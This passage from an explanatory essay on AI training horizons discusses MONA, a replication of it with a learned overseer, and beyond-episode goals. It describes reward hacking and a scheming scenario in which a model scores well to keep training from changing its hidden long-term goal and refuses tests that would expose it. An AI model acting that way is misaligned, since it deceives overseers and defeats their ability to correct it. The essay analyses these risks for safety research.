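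Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best agent trained this way never used the hack, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath notes that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The result therefore does not show whether a realistic overseer would preserve MONA's safety, its usefulness or both.

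### What training rewards and what a model comes to want

Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA only removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise provide for hacks lasting several steps, and doesn't guarantee that a system will avoid them. Earlier training might have given a model other motives, or a "character" that leads it to pursue such plans anyway. In 2020, the researcher Richard Ngo raised a similar objection to short-sighted training.

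The horizon of a training process determines which consequences can affect how training changes an agent. It is separate from what the agent wants, which the discount matrices in earlier sections describe. *Scheming AIs* calls this horizon the incentivised episode, meaning the period over which training actively pushes a model to get reward. A goal that extends beyond this period is a beyond-episode goal.

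There is good reason to expect training to discourage goals that extend beyond the training episode. Suppose a laundry robot trains in ten-minute episodes and cares about all the laundry it will ever fold. Whenever it spends time on something that helps only after the episode, such as oiling its joints, it receives less reward than a robot that cares only about the current ten minutes. Training will then tend to make it care only about the current episode.

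This pressure is stronger when the two goals conflict more often. If the robot gives up 5 units of reward for later benefits in one episode out of 1,000, it loses an average of only 0.005 units per episode. If the goals never conflict, the two robots behave identically, so training doesn't favor either goal. Whichever goal the robot happens to develop first can persist.

*Scheming AIs* describes two ways in which beyond-episode goals could lead to more serious trouble. A model might develop such a goal by chance, as in the example, and later learn that it is in training. It would then have a reason to earn high rewards in every episode, so that training does not change its goal and it can pursue the goal afterwards. The goal would then no longer cause even the small loss of reward that might have led training to correct it. Alternatively, training might create the long-term goal because a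 model that has one, and understands its situation, tries hard to score well.

An overseer's approval could also encourage long-term goals directly. *Two concepts of an episode* gives the example of a company that rewards a model in the short term for actions that seem likely to maximise long-term profit. The model might learn to seek the short-term reward, but if the company judges well enough, the highest-reward policy could be one that aims at long-term profit. The approval in MONA is a reward of this kind. The better the overseer's foresight, the more closely a model that shares the overseer's long-term aims would match what training rewards.

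This needn't defeat MONA's purpose, because its designers want, roughly, a model that pursues the overseer's aims in ways the overseer understands. But it means that training one step at a time is a poor way to produce an agent with no concern for the future.

A model might also divide up time differently from its trainers. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a system shaped by reward might want to get a high reward for the current episode, to have each action reinforced, or to be deployed whatever its reward. Wanting each action reinforced gives it a shorter horizon than the episode, while wanting to be deployed can give it a much longer one. A model that considers every copy with its weights to be itself could also care about rewards in other episodes.

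Experiments give some support to both sides. Two support short training horizons, because behaviour closely followed the horizon used in training. Models trained with MONA tried multi-step hacks during training but didn't learn them. The simulated one-legged robot described earlier learned to ignore how it would land after its time ran out.

However, Farquhar and colleagues note that language models write coherent paragraphs even though they first learn to predict one word or part of a word at a time. The models' answers about money probably come from text in which people discuss such choices, since no training process lasts long enough for the models to have learned by waiting years for a reward. A system can evidently learn to reason about distant outcomes, and to rank them, from training that never rewarded it for bringing them about.

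Ranking distant outcomes in answer to a question is different from working towards them, and none of these experiments shows a model giving up reward in one episode for reward in a later one. Researchers could test for this by offering a model that trade, but a model hiding a long-term goal would have a reason to refuse it. Examining the network might avoid that problem, but the patterns that Rios-Sialer and colleagues found represent the time span a question is about and which answer the model favours. Nobody has yet shown that they also reveal how far ahead a model's own goals extend.
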